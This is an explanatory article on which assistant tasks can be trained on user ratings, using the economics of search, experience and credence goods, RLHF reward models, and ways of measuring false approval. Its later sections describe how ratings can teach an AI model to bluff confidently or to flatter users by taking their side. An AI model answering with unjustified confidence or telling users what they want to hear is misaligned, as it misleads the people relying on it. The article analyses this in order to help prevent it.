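# Which AI assistant tasks can be trained on user ratings: search, experience and credence tasks

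## Search, experience and credence goods, and how ratings train an assistant

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained partly on people's judgements. A person marks an answer good or bad, or picks the better of two, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers of the kind people approve. Whether this makes the assistant more accurate depends on whether the person can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Someone who asks for a shorter version of a paragraph can judge the result by reading it, but someone who asks whether a lease clause is enforceable usually cannot tell if the answer is right, and may never find out. Economists have studied the same problem among buyers and sellers since the early 1970s, and they sort goods by when, if ever, the buyer can judge their quality. These categories fit the tasks people give an assistant fairly well, with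 some exceptions that matter for training.

### Three classes of goods

The American economist Phillip Nelson drew the original distinction in *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970). He distinguished a brand's search qualities, which a buyer can inspect before paying, from its experience qualities, which the buyer discovers only after purchase. Nelson restated the distinction in *Advertising as Information* (1974), using the style of a dress as an example of a search quality and the taste of a brand of canned tuna as an example of an experience quality.

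Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which a buyer, even after purchase, cannot evaluate in normal use or can evaluate only at considerable expense. In the standard example, car repair, the owner drives away in a car that runs but cannot tell whether it needed the new part.

One product can have qualities of all three kinds. *Credence Services* (Lantzy, Stewart and Hamilton, 2014) gives the example of a restaurant meal: the diner reads the price before ordering, learns how the dish tastes by eating it, and cannot verify even afterwards that the ingredients were organic. Similarly, a buyer of Nelson's tinned tuna can judge its taste by eating it but cannot tell whether dolphins were harmed in catching it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) lists dolphin-friendly tuna among the typical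 credence cases. When economists call a whole product a credence good, they mean that its most important qualities are of the credence kind. The classes also differ by degree. *An examination of perceived risk, information search and behavioral intentions* (Mitra, Reiss and Capella, 1999) found that the risk buyers perceive in a service rises along a continuum from search through experience to credence.

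A buyer may be unable to judge a purchase because they lack expertise, like the car owner, or because checking is too much trouble, like the diner. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) describes a customer who can judge afterwards whether a repair was sufficient, but not whether it was necessary. The mechanic sells the diagnosis together with the repair because doing both at once is cheaper, so the customer's only source of information is also the person who profits from the repair. Even an agronomist in the diner's place would need a laboratory test or a visit to the farm to be sure, and hardly any diners do either for a salad.

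The class of a good depends partly on the buyer's expertise. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, point out that a patient with medical training may face no credence problem. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person's chance of undergoing one of seven major operations was a third higher than that of a physician or a member of a physician's family. This figure is only suggestive, because physicians' families may differ from other people in more than knowledge. Whether a medical treatment is a credence good therefore depends on how much the patient knows and how much they will pay to find out more.

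### Why repeat custom disciplines some sellers and not others

On Nelson's account, the main thing that restrains a seller of experience goods is that the buyer may not come back. The argument fits in one line of algebra. Let m be the margin on each sale (price less average production cost), I the number of initial sales, q the probability that a first-time buyer buys again, and A the cost of advertising. Then

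profit = mI + mIq − A

If a false claim would bring in no extra first-time buyers, truthfulness affects profit only through q. Since q is higher when the product turns out as advertised, honesty is more profitable. Nelson did not think this covered every claim. The maker of a stomach remedy, for example, has a reason to call it the most soothing on the market even if it is the least soothing. Still, the mechanism is strong, and Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, showed that a higher price can strengthen it, because a seller who earns more on each sale loses more when a customer leaves. Reviews extend the mechanism to strangers, since a tourist who will never return to a restaurant can still warn other diners.

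The mechanism does not work for credence qualities. If the car owner cannot tell a necessary repair from an unnecessary one, q is the same in both cases, and the part of the formula that rewarded honesty no longer does. But q still depends on what the owner can see, such as a friendly manner or a modest fee, so the garage has good reason to invest in those.

*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes a field experiment, published by Schneider in 2012, that comes close to showing this. An undercover customer took a car to garages, telling some mechanics that he was new in town and looking for a reliable garage, and others that he was about to move away. Mechanics who could hope for repeat business charged a diagnosis fee about 37% lower, but Schneider found no evidence that the prospect of a return visit changed what they did to the car. More than half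 of the repairs in the study were unnecessary. Presumably customers notice the fee but cannot judge the repairs.

Laboratory markets give roughly the same result. Dulleck and colleagues had 936 participants trade as buyers and sellers of a credence good, and found that letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before had little effect on the market's efficiency. They contrast this with an earlier experiment by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in which sellers provided an experience good more efficiently once they could build a reputation. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer reviewed the studies up to 2020 and found that reputation had no particularly systematic effect on fraud in credence markets.

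Reviews of credence goods have some value. In *The Value of Rating Systems in Credence Goods Markets*, Angerer, Glätzle-Rützler and colleagues (2025) gave buyers a public five-star system in an experimental market where experts knew better than buyers which level of service was appropriate. Market outcomes improved significantly, probably because buyers can judge some aspects of most credence goods. For example, a patient who cannot assess a diagnosis can still report in a rating that the pain did not go away.

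Written reviews reflect the same limits. Lantzy and colleagues analysed 158 Yelp reviews and found more unsupported claims in reviews of doctors and mechanics than in reviews of hair stylists, masseuses and house cleaners. A patient can report that the doctor arrived three minutes early, which is evidence of promptness, but will rarely have evidence that the doctor's knowledge is up to date. In a follow-up experiment, readers reasonably found claims about credence qualities less credible. A company that trains a model on a bare thumbs-up has no text to read, so it cannot make the same adjustment.

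### From judgements to a trained model

Ratings change an assistant through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The company starts with a language model that already writes fluent answers and collects people's judgements of its answers. Usually, the model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. The company repeats this many thousands of times, with many people and prompts.

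It then fits a reward model to these choices. A reward model is a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, its estimate of how well people would like that answer. To get from choices to numbers, developers normally use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Write r(x, a) for the score of answer a to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that a person prefers a to b:

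P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(x, a)) / [exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b))]

The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, a gap of 1 means about 73% of people are predicted to prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 raises that to about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. Suppose one of two answers about a drug interaction is right and the other is wrong, and the raters cannot tell which. If the answers read equally well, the raters split evenly and the reward model learns to score them the same. If the wrong answer sounds more assured and 73% of raters choose it, the reward model learns to score it one point higher. Hiring ten times as many raters of the same kind would measure the 73% more precisely but would not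 correct the scores.

Training against the reward model comes last. The assistant answers a large number of fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, so that the quantity they maximise is the average of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

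where y is the assistant's answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the assistant in training gives to that answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability the starting model gave to it, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty the assistant tends to drift towards odd text that happens to score well. No person needs to read any of the answers at this stage, which is what makes the method cheap. It also means that one mistaken habit in the original judgements can shape a very large number of answers. (Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons, but the best known of them rest on the same formula.)

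### Users and paid raters

The judgements come from two groups, paid raters and users. The company or a contractor hires paid raters to compare or grade answers. A user rating comes from the person who asked the question, most often as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down beneath the answer.

The company can select paid raters for expertise, give them written instructions and pay them to look things up. But they are rating answers to other people's questions, so they do not know what the asker had already tried, and they seldom cook the recipe or use the software for long. In Nelson's example, they would be judging canned tuna without tasting it. Users know what they wanted and may later act on the answer and see the result, so only they can reliably judge experience qualities. However, the company may ask for their rating before they know the result.

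It also matters whether users rate a single answer or compare two. A developer can fit a reward model to single thumbs by treating the chance of a thumbs-up as 1 / (1 + exp(−r(x, y))). Anything that raises or lowers the ratings of both answers equally, such as the rater's generosity or the pleasantness of the subject, cancels out in a paired comparison but still affects a single thumb. A user who learns, correctly, that a visa application is likely to fail may press thumbs-down, with no second answer to show that the news would have been the same. Users also choose whether to rate at all, so the thumbs a company receives are not a random sample of what its users thought. Paired comparisons can mislead too, because a rater who has no idea which answer is right will normally still pick one.

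### How far the analogy holds

User ratings shape a model in training much as reviews shape the behavior of a seller who depends on them. In both cases, people can reward only what they can see. Schneider's mechanics lowered the fee but didn't change the repairs. Similarly, ratings may improve an assistant's tone and presentation while leaving its accuracy unchanged or making it worse.

Economists use "fraud" in these markets to mean deliberate deception, as when a mechanic diagnoses a car correctly and then misreports the diagnosis for money. An assistant, by contrast, has no profit motive, and it can give a wrong answer without having the right one available. The closest economic term is probably "mistreatment", which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer use for a service that does not match what the customer needs.

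The missing motive is not very reassuring. Reviews influence sellers through what they expect and want, and sellers do not all want the same thing. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report a test in which fewer than a quarter of experimental sellers behaved as the standard assumption of self-interest implies, which helps explain why a market with no protections for buyers did better than theory predicted. Training leaves less room for such variation, because the algorithm directly strengthens whatever scored well, without anyone intending the result. Other stages of training may well make an assistant more honest, but ratings do not reward honesty where raters cannot see the difference.

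Raters, unlike buyers, may also have nothing to lose. The owner of a badly repaired car pays for the repair and then for another one. A paid rater who approves a wrong answer loses nothing, and a user who presses thumbs-up ten seconds after reading has not lost anything yet. Economic theory also assumes that buyers of credence goods know how little they can judge and are therefore wary, but Lantzy and colleagues note that this assumption had hardly been tested. Even if it holds for people spending their own money at a garage, it may not hold for someone rating a free answer.

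Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022), in *Algorithmic advice as a credence good*, argued from an online experiment that algorithmic advice has traits of a credence good. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, credit them with the idea and use it to model competition between AI companies. Both papers apply the label to the algorithm or service as a whole, which is too coarse for deciding which ratings to train on. The same person may ask the same assistant to shorten an email and then to advise on whether to contest a will, and a thumbs-up is much better evidence of quality for the email than for the legal advice.

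## How to sort a task by what its user can check

The economists' classes apply to an assistant's tasks with small changes. The user can judge the answer to a search task by reading it, and the answer to an experience task only after acting on it. They can't judge the answer to a credence task even after acting on it, or could do so only by spending more time or money than they are willing to.

It is easiest to start from a specific fault, because an answer can go wrong in several ways and the user may be able to see some of them but not others. For a bread recipe, one fault might be that the oven temperature is too high. The team then asks three questions about the person who sent the request:

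1. Would this user see the fault on reading the answer? If so, the task is a search task as far as this fault goes.
2. If not, will an outcome that reveals the fault reach the user, how soon, and could the user trace it to the answer? If an outcome arrives and points back to the answer, this is an experience task.
3. If not, could the user pay for a check, in money or in time, and would they? If they would, the task counts as search when the check comes before they act and as experience when it comes after. If they would not, it is a credence task.

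The bread burns the same afternoon and the baker has the recipe on the counter, so the oven temperature belongs in the experience class.

### When an outcome counts as evidence

The second question is the hardest to answer, because an outcome can arrive and still reveal very little. Let g be the chance that things turn out well after a right answer, and b the chance that they turn out well after a wrong one. By Bayes' rule, a good outcome multiplies the odds that the answer was right by

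g / b

Suppose a shopkeeper asks for a spreadsheet formula and compares its total with the till receipts. If a right formula matches 99% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time, a match multiplies the odds that the formula is right by about 20. Now suppose someone asks for a cold remedy, and 95% of colds clear up within ten days with or without it. Recovery within ten days multiplies the odds that the remedy works by 1, so it is no evidence, although the user may well feel grateful.

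Taking two drugs together is a weaker test of an assistant's answer about their safety than it seems. Suppose that 1% of people feel ill in any given week, and that 3% do if they take two drugs that an assistant has wrongly called safe together. A week without symptoms multiplies the odds that the answer was right by 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02. Feeling ill would be better evidence, but 97 of every 100 people who received the wrong answer don't feel ill that week.

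How long a failure takes to appear also matters. A badly drafted will may fail in a way that is obvious to everyone and easy to trace, but only after the user has died and can no longer rate the help.

The third question has two halves because many people could check an answer and few do. Roughly speaking, a user will pay for a check if

c < pL

where c is the cost of the check, p is the user's own estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, and L is the loss if it is. Take a tax answer that an accountant would review for $300, where a mistake would cost $2,000. A user who thinks there is a 5% chance of error expects to lose $100 and skips the accountant. If the real chance is 20%, the expected loss is $400 and the check was worth buying. An answer that sounds confident lowers p, so it can turn a task that the user would have checked into a credence task. Tools that make an answer easier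 to check work on c instead.

### Sort qualities, not subjects

Tasks should be sorted by what the user can check rather than by subject, because a user may be able to check one quality of a response but not another. Suppose the owner of a small club asks for a script that saves entries from a web form in a database. The owner tries the form and it works. But the script may paste whatever a visitor types straight into a database command, which would let a stranger read or delete the membership list. The form works normally for honest visitors, so the owner has no reason to suspect a problem. Whether the script works is an experience quality, which the owner learns about within a minute, while its security is a credence quality.

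As with goods, the class also changes with the user's expertise. A security engineer would probably spot the hole on reading the script, and an accountant can check a tax answer by reading it, much as other people can check an email.

Usage categories based on subject or style do not match the classes either. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) separates factual questions, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon, from requests for guidance fitted to the user, such as a workout plan. A runner can look up the times in a minute, but sees the plan's result only on race day, when the weather and a bad night's sleep can also affect it.

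*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), by Erlei, Cau and colleagues, reports an experiment on the market for AI systems that used a similar split between visible and hidden qualities. Each system had an accuracy score and a separate data-quality score, which stood for how well it would generalise. Participants who saw only the accuracy score avoided poor systems much better than those who saw neither score, but the benefit shrank when poor systems were common. Participants who saw both scores still delegated only about 58% of their predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time. People can evidently have the information they need and make limited use of it, which is a reason to ask what users would do as well as what they could do.

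### Ten requests

The table splits ten requests into their qualities. The user in each case has no professional training in the subject and reads the answer with ordinary care.

| Request | What the user sees on reading | What an outcome may reveal | What the user will probably never learn | Class of the main quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite an email to a landlord | Tone, length, whether the meaning survived | Whether the landlord replies | Whether other wording would have worked better | Search |
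| Recommend a restaurant | Whether it suits the stated budget and district | The food, the service, whether it is open | Whether the kitchen is clean | Experience |
| Write a spreadsheet formula | Little, beyond its length | An error message, or a total that clashes with a known figure | A wrong result in a rare case, such as a blank cell | Experience |
| Write a script for a web form | Little | Whether the form works | Whether an attacker could misuse it | Experience for function, credence for security |
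| Say whether two drugs interact | Whether the answer covers both drugs | A strong and immediate reaction | A small rise in risk | Credence |
| Draft a contract clause | Whether it covers the right subject | A dispute, perhaps years later | Whether a court would enforce it, if no dispute arises | Credence |
| Answer a tax question | Whether it addresses the question | A letter from the tax office | A deduction the answer missed | Credence |
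| Give the date of a historical event | Whether it gives a date | Usually nothing | Whether the date is right, unless the user looks it up | Credence, with a cheap check |
| Summarise a report the user has not read | Clarity and length | A colleague's objection in a meeting | What the summary left out | Credence |
| Advise on a quarrel with a sister | Whether the advice seems kind and practical | Whether the sister calls back | Whether another approach would have gone better | Experience, with a weak trace |

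Omissions are generally harder to notice than false statements. The tax office may write to the user if a tax answer invents a deduction, but if the answer misses one, the user pays too much and hears nothing. Similarly, someone reading a summary of a report may catch a sentence that makes no sense, but can't notice that the report's main warning is missing without opening the report, which the summary was meant to save them from doing. The same summary is a search task for someone who wrote the report or has just read it.

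The historical date is a credence task for a different reason from the contract clause. Almost anyone can check a date, but users rarely do. If a user looks up the date before rating the answer, the task becomes a search task, so it would be useful for a company to know which users checked.

If a training pipeline needs one label for each request, it is sensible to use the class of whichever quality would harm the user most if it failed. For the web form, that depends on what the database holds. The request can probably be labelled experience if the database holds a club's tea-making rota, but not if it holds members' bank details. Separate labels for each quality are better where the pipeline allows them, because a rating can then count as evidence of whether the script works without counting as evidence of whether it is secure.

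### Two meanings of "verifiable"

AI developers often call a task verifiable when a program can check the answer. Chatterji and colleagues list this kind of training, reinforcement learning against "a function that knows the true response", among the ways to improve a chatbot. Economists who write about credence goods care whether the buyer can verify quality. A task can meet either standard without meeting the other.

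| | A program can check it | No program can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| **The user can check it** | A completed sudoku; a paragraph cut to under 100 words | Whether the user likes a poem; whether an email sounds friendly |
| **The user cannot check it** | A very long formal proof; whether a script passes 10,000 tests the user cannot follow | Whether a court would enforce a clause; whether a summary kept what mattered in an unread report |

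"Program" here means software that applies fixed rules, such as a calculator or a proof checker. This excludes language models that grade answers, because their grades are judgments that may be wrong.

The clearest case of an answer that is certain but unreadable is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released the proof in November 2026, having found it with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Someone who read one line a second without sleeping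 would need about 197 days to finish it. A shorter version, which the mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), has 76,000 lines and would take about 21 hours at the same pace. A reader's thumbs-up would add no evidence that the proof is correct beyond the computer checks.

By contrast, no program can settle whether a poem for a friend's birthday is good, but the person who asked for it can judge it by reading it.

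A program's result also covers only the quality the program tests. Lean establishes that the proof proves the statement as written, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, which takes far less reading than checking the proof. Tests of ordinary code give a weaker guarantee because they cover only the cases their author thought of, so the club's web form could pass every test and still be open to attack.

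The four cells need different training signals. Where a program can check a quality, its verdict is usually better evidence than a rating, whether or not the user could also check it. Where only the user can check it, ratings are the natural source of evidence. The bottom right cell, where neither can check it, is the difficult one, and it contains many of the questions people would otherwise pay a professional to answer.

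### Questions with no agreed answer

A credence task has a right answer that the user cannot check. Some requests have no right answer, and classifying them as credence tasks leads to the wrong remedy.

With matters of taste, the user is the authority. If someone asks for a poem and likes the result, no expert can show that they do not like it, so these requests belong with search tasks. (A user can still tire of a poem, or regret a tattoo, so taste can have an experience side as well.)

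Questions of value are harder to sort. Whether a court would enforce a clause that stops a junior employee from joining a competitor is a credence question for most people. Whether it is fair to ask the employee to sign the clause is a question of value, and two lawyers who agree about the law may disagree about it. A practical test is to imagine several well-informed people with unlimited time to investigate. If we would expect them to agree on an answer, the user lacks access to the relevant information, and a better-informed rater could help. If they would still disagree, an expert's rating mostly adds one more opinion.

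The quarrel with the sister contains both kinds of question. "She will probably calm down if you wait a week" is a prediction, and the user may find out that it was wrong. "You were right to be angry" is a judgement, which the sister would presumably dispute. A thumbs-up on the judgement shows that the user agrees with it, and users who have just quarrelled tend to think they were right. Training on those ratings would teach the assistant to take the user's side, and using more expert raters would only replace the users' values with the experts'. A developer can reasonably grade narrower qualities of such an answer, such as whether it represents the sister's position fairly or says that the assistant has heard only one side.

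The test is sometimes hard to apply. On nutrition and parenting, experts may disagree because the evidence is poor or because their values differ. Splitting the answer again and sorting each claim separately helps.

### How much use falls in each class

Usage studies give some idea of how many ratings are involved, but they do not sort messages by what the user can check. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares the studies by Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI and finds that all three companies used language models to match conversations to a US government list of work activities. OpenAI also sorts by topic, and Anthropic by type of output. Sorting these categories into search, experience and credence tasks requires further judgement.

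The most detailed breakdown comes from Chatterji and colleagues, who sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and used a language model to classify one message from each into one of 24 categories. Rediff's *How The World Uses ChatGPT* (2025) gives rounded shares for most of them. The assignment below puts each category in the class that seems to fit its main quality for a typical user.

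| Class | Categories, with their percentage of messages | Total, 2024–25 | Rough total, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Editing or critiquing the user's text 11; personal writing 8; images and other media 6; creative ideas 4; fiction 1 | 30% | 27% |
| Experience | Tutoring 10; how-to advice 9; programming 4; maths and data analysis 3; products 2; recipes 1 | 29% | 26% |
| Credence | Specific information 18; health, fitness and self-care 6; translation 5; arguments and summaries 4 | 33% | 30% |
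| Not sorted | Self-expression 4; other or unclear 5 | 9% | 16% |

Neither column adds up to exactly 100, because of rounding. The last column updates the estimate with OpenAI's newest data. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 practical guidance made up 28.1% of requests, writing 21.4%, multimedia 8.8% and technical help 4.6%. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) puts looking things up at about the same share as writing, so the table uses 21% for it. The table also assumes that the mix within each topic has not changed since 2025, which is probably not quite true. On these assumptions, all three classes shrank a little while chat and unclassified messages grew.

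About a third of ordinary use is therefore credence tasks, but this estimate is uncertain, mainly because of requests for specific information. These count as credence tasks because people who ask an assistant in order to avoid looking something up will probably not look it up afterwards. If they all did, the credence share for 2024–25 would fall to about 15%. The share could also be higher, because not everyone can check tutoring. A student whose teacher marks the homework finds out whether the explanation was right, but an adult who is curious about black holes does not. Moving tutoring, maths and data analysis into credence would raise the share to about 46%. A later paper on India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), points out that the companies set the categories themselves and do not release the conversations, so outsiders cannot easily settle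 how large the share is.

Claude has a different mix of tasks. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) classified conversations with Claude by what they produced. Explanations were the most common output at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth of conversations, which suggests that Claude has a larger share of experience tasks than ChatGPT. These figures cover Anthropic's chat and Cowork products but not its coding agent, Claude Code. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) also excludes a coding agent, Codex, along with enterprise accounts, so it probably understates business and technical use.

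Work requests can be as hard to check as personal ones. In *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (2026), Rijo reports that decisions accounted for 21.6% of US work requests, and that requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year. The results of a business decision often arrive late and have many causes, so the user may never learn whether the advice was good.

The mix of tasks also varies by date. Anthropic found that personal use rose from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, with a shift towards emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. On April 14, the day before the US tax filing deadline, tax conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Ratings from a Sunday or from mid-April probably cover a larger share of credence tasks than ratings from an ordinary Tuesday, so a team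 that samples only one week will get the proportions wrong.

### Common mistakes

High approval does not show that users can judge the answers. Chatterji and colleagues had a model check the user's next message to ChatGPT for signs of satisfaction. Good reactions outnumbered bad ones by more than seven to one for self-expression, but only by 2.7 to one for technical help and 1.7 to one for multimedia. Failures in the two lowest-scoring topics tend to be easy to see, as when a script crashes or a hand in a portrait has six fingers. The ratios do not prove that visible failures explain the lower approval, since ChatGPT may have been worse at images, but they give no reason to trust the ratings more in the topics that scored well.

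OpenAI's split between "asking" (the assistant tells the user something) and "doing" (it does work for the user) can similarly mislead about what users can check. The classifier's instructions include "Who was president after Lincoln?" as an example of asking, and a user can look up the answer in seconds. One of the examples of doing is to extract the companies, people and dates from a text, and a user who gets back a neat table with two names missing is unlikely to notice.

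A task with a single correct answer can also be harder for its user to check than it looks. Anthropic rated translation among the kinds of output that leave the least to Claude's own judgement, since the original text largely determines the result. But many people ask for a translation because they cannot read one of the two languages, so they can judge at most whether the result reads well.

Teams also tend to sort tasks by what they themselves can check. An engineer at an AI company may see at a glance that a script is unsafe and forget that most people who ask for scripts cannot. To avoid this, teams should write down who is asking before they answer the three questions. If they don't know, they should assume less expertise, because wrongly discarding a good rating usually does less harm than training on a bad one. Later, they can measure how often real users approve wrong answers and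 correct the sort.

Finally, a sort can go out of date when the product changes, even if the requests stay the same. The first of the three questions, whether this user would see the fault on reading, assumes that the user reads the output. Anthropic found that the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained a single human prompt. A user who goes through 13 rounds has presumably read the post closely, but one who sends a single prompt may only glance at the result before publishing it.

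## Measuring whether approval follows correctness

A team that sorts a task into a class is guessing what its users will notice. It can test the guess before training on any ratings by checking which already-rated answers were right and whether users approved those more often. For each class of task, the team measures three approval rates: r for confident right answers, w (the false approval rate) for confident wrong answers, and h for hedged answers, in which the assistant states its uncertainty or declines to commit.

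The rule given earlier for outcomes works for ratings too. A thumbs-up multiplies the odds that a confident answer was right by

r / w

If users approve 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, a thumbs-up multiplies the odds that an answer is right by nine. If they approve 50% of the wrong ones, it multiplies those odds by only 1.8. If they approve right and wrong answers equally often, the odds don't change, and thumbs-up are no evidence of accuracy, however many there are.

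### Running the test

The team draws a random sample of rated answers from each class, removes the ratings, and gives the answers to experts who can determine whether they are correct, such as tax advisers for tax questions. The experts first mark each answer as confident or hedged, then mark the confident ones right or wrong, looking up whatever they need. The team restores the ratings and counts approvals only after the experts finish. An answer with several qualities needs a separate count for each, such as whether a script works and whether it is safe.

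Experts should grade answers without seeing the user ratings, because they may look less hard for mistakes in a popular answer. They also should not know who wrote the answer. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had physicians grade medical answers by doctors and by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Physicians who knew the source graded the AI answers significantly lower for accuracy, while a separate group who did not know it found no significant difference. Hiding the source takes no extra effort, so it is worth doing even though the groups had only three and six physicians, respectively.

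Hedged answers include both refusals and best guesses with a warning, which are very different for users to receive. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking et al., 2023), telling language models to answer cautiously raised refusals from 3.5% of answers to 24%, and refusing lowered people's overall scores more than any other fault did. A team that counts refusals and warnings together will probably underestimate how much users like the warnings.

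The experts will also make mistakes, and even a low error rate can distort w substantially. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 confident answers are wrong, and that experts mislabel 5% of both the right and the wrong answers. They will mark 140 answers wrong, including 45 that are right. If users approve 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, the team will measure a false approval rate of about 63% instead of 50%. A second expert should therefore check every answer that the first marks wrong.

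The false approval rate is also subject to sampling error. With 200 wrong answers and a rate of 50%, the 95% margin is about 7 percentage points either way, and halving it takes 800 wrong answers. Finding wrong answers can take a lot of expert time. If the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, the experts must label about 2,000 confident answers to find 200 wrong ones, which takes more than 330 hours at ten minutes each. The team can avoid some of this work by sampling more heavily where it expects errors, as long as it weights the results back to the original mix. The margin also assumes that each rating is independent, so it is too narrow if a few users left most of the ratings.

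### The users who do not rate

Only a small minority of users rate answers, and a larger sample does not correct for differences between those who rate and those who don't. Suppose 2,000 people receive wrong answers and half of them are pleased. If 1% of the pleased users and 3% of the displeased users rate the answer, the team records 10 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down. The false approval rate is then 25% among raters, but 50% among everyone who received a wrong answer. If instead 3% of the pleased users and 1% of the displeased users rate the answer, the recorded rate is 75%.

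If the team plans to train on the raw thumbs, it needs the recorded rates, because those thumbs will shape the model. To find out whether users can judge the task at all, it needs the rates among all users, which it can estimate by asking a random sample to rate an answer. Some people will ignore the request, but comparing the sample's ratings with the voluntary thumbs still gives an idea of how much bias voluntary rating introduces.

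Ratings also depend on what else raters are asked to do. Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores from two groups, one of which also checked the answers for a list of errors. That group's overall scores followed the errors more closely. A survey that asks "Was this accurate?" before asking for a thumbs up or down will therefore make users look more discerning than they normally are.

Wrong answers also tend to come from harder questions. A user with a complicated tax problem may be unhappy with any answer, which would lower w even if the user didn't spot the error. Comparing right and wrong answers of similar length on the same topic removes some of this bias.

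### When ratings reward bluffing

To bluff, in this setting, is to answer confidently when the chance of being right is too low to justify it. The three approval rates determine when training on ratings favours this. Let p be the chance that a confident answer to a certain kind of question is right. Users then approve confident answers at an average rate of

p × r + (1 − p) × w

and hedged answers at the rate h. As long as r is larger than w, the confident answer scores higher when

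p > (h − w) / (r − w)

The right-hand side is the bluffing threshold, the probability of being right above which ratings favour a confident answer. The table uses r = 0.9 and h = 0.6, and all its figures are illustrative.

| False approval rate, w | Bluffing threshold | When ratings favour a confident answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.625 | When it has at least five chances in eight of being right |
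| 0.5 | 0.25 | Even when it is wrong almost three times in four |
| 0.8 | None | Always |

If users approve wrong answers more often than honest admissions of doubt (w > h), bluffing always earns more approval than hedging. If they approve admissions of doubt more often than right answers (h > r), hedging always earns more, and training pushes the assistant towards never committing to an answer.

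Even when users catch every error, so that w is zero, part of the problem remains. The threshold is then h/r, or about 0.67 in this example, because people like a right answer better than a hedge. These ratings would favour a confident answer once it is more than about 67% likely to be right, but a developer might reasonably want an assistant to call two drugs safe together only when it is at least 95% likely to be right.

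Sampling error in w produces a larger error in the threshold. In the middle row of the table, a margin of error of 7 points on w means the threshold could be anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.36. Even 0.36 is low enough to rule out training on these ratings alone, so the team would not need to pay for more labels.

The derivation compares approval rates, but a reward model fitted to individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings produces scores on the log-odds scale described earlier. If the reward model cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the change of scale does not affect the threshold, because all confident answers get the same score, and that score is higher than the score for hedges exactly when confident answers have the higher average approval. If it can distinguish them, the threshold shifts somewhat, falling from 0.25 to about 0.18 in the middle row.

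If the reward model barely distinguishes hard questions from easy ones, a confident style that earns approval on the easy questions will spread to the hard ones.

### How often people miss errors

Published studies have partly measured whether approval follows correctness, mostly with paid participants and models that are now several generations old. Hosking and colleagues come closest to directly testing whether confident wording hides mistakes. They used hidden instructions to make 2023 language models write either assertively or cautiously, and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors in the answers. The tasks were how-to questions, product descriptions and article summaries. The researchers then checked a subset of the answers themselves to estimate the true number of errors. The figures below leave out refusals.

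| Style of answer | Share in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Share in which the authors did | Most the crowdworkers can have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column is the first figure divided by the second. This treats every error the crowdworkers marked as real, which favors them, yet they still missed at least nine in ten of the assertive answers that contained factual errors.

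The authors were not ideal experts, since they knew what they were testing. They also checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the 24.6% has a margin of error of roughly 11 points, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is about twice that. It is less certain that assertive answers contained more errors than ordinary ones. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

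An earlier experiment in the paper suggests that missing an error is close to approving the answer, although a reader may dislike a wrong answer for some other reason. Hosking and colleagues measured how much each kind of error lowered the overall score, and factual errors that annotators had marked lowered it much less than refusals did. So even when people notice a factual error, it may not lower the score much. Overall quality scores also rose with how assertive people found the answer (a correlation of 0.68), but good answers may simply sound more assured.

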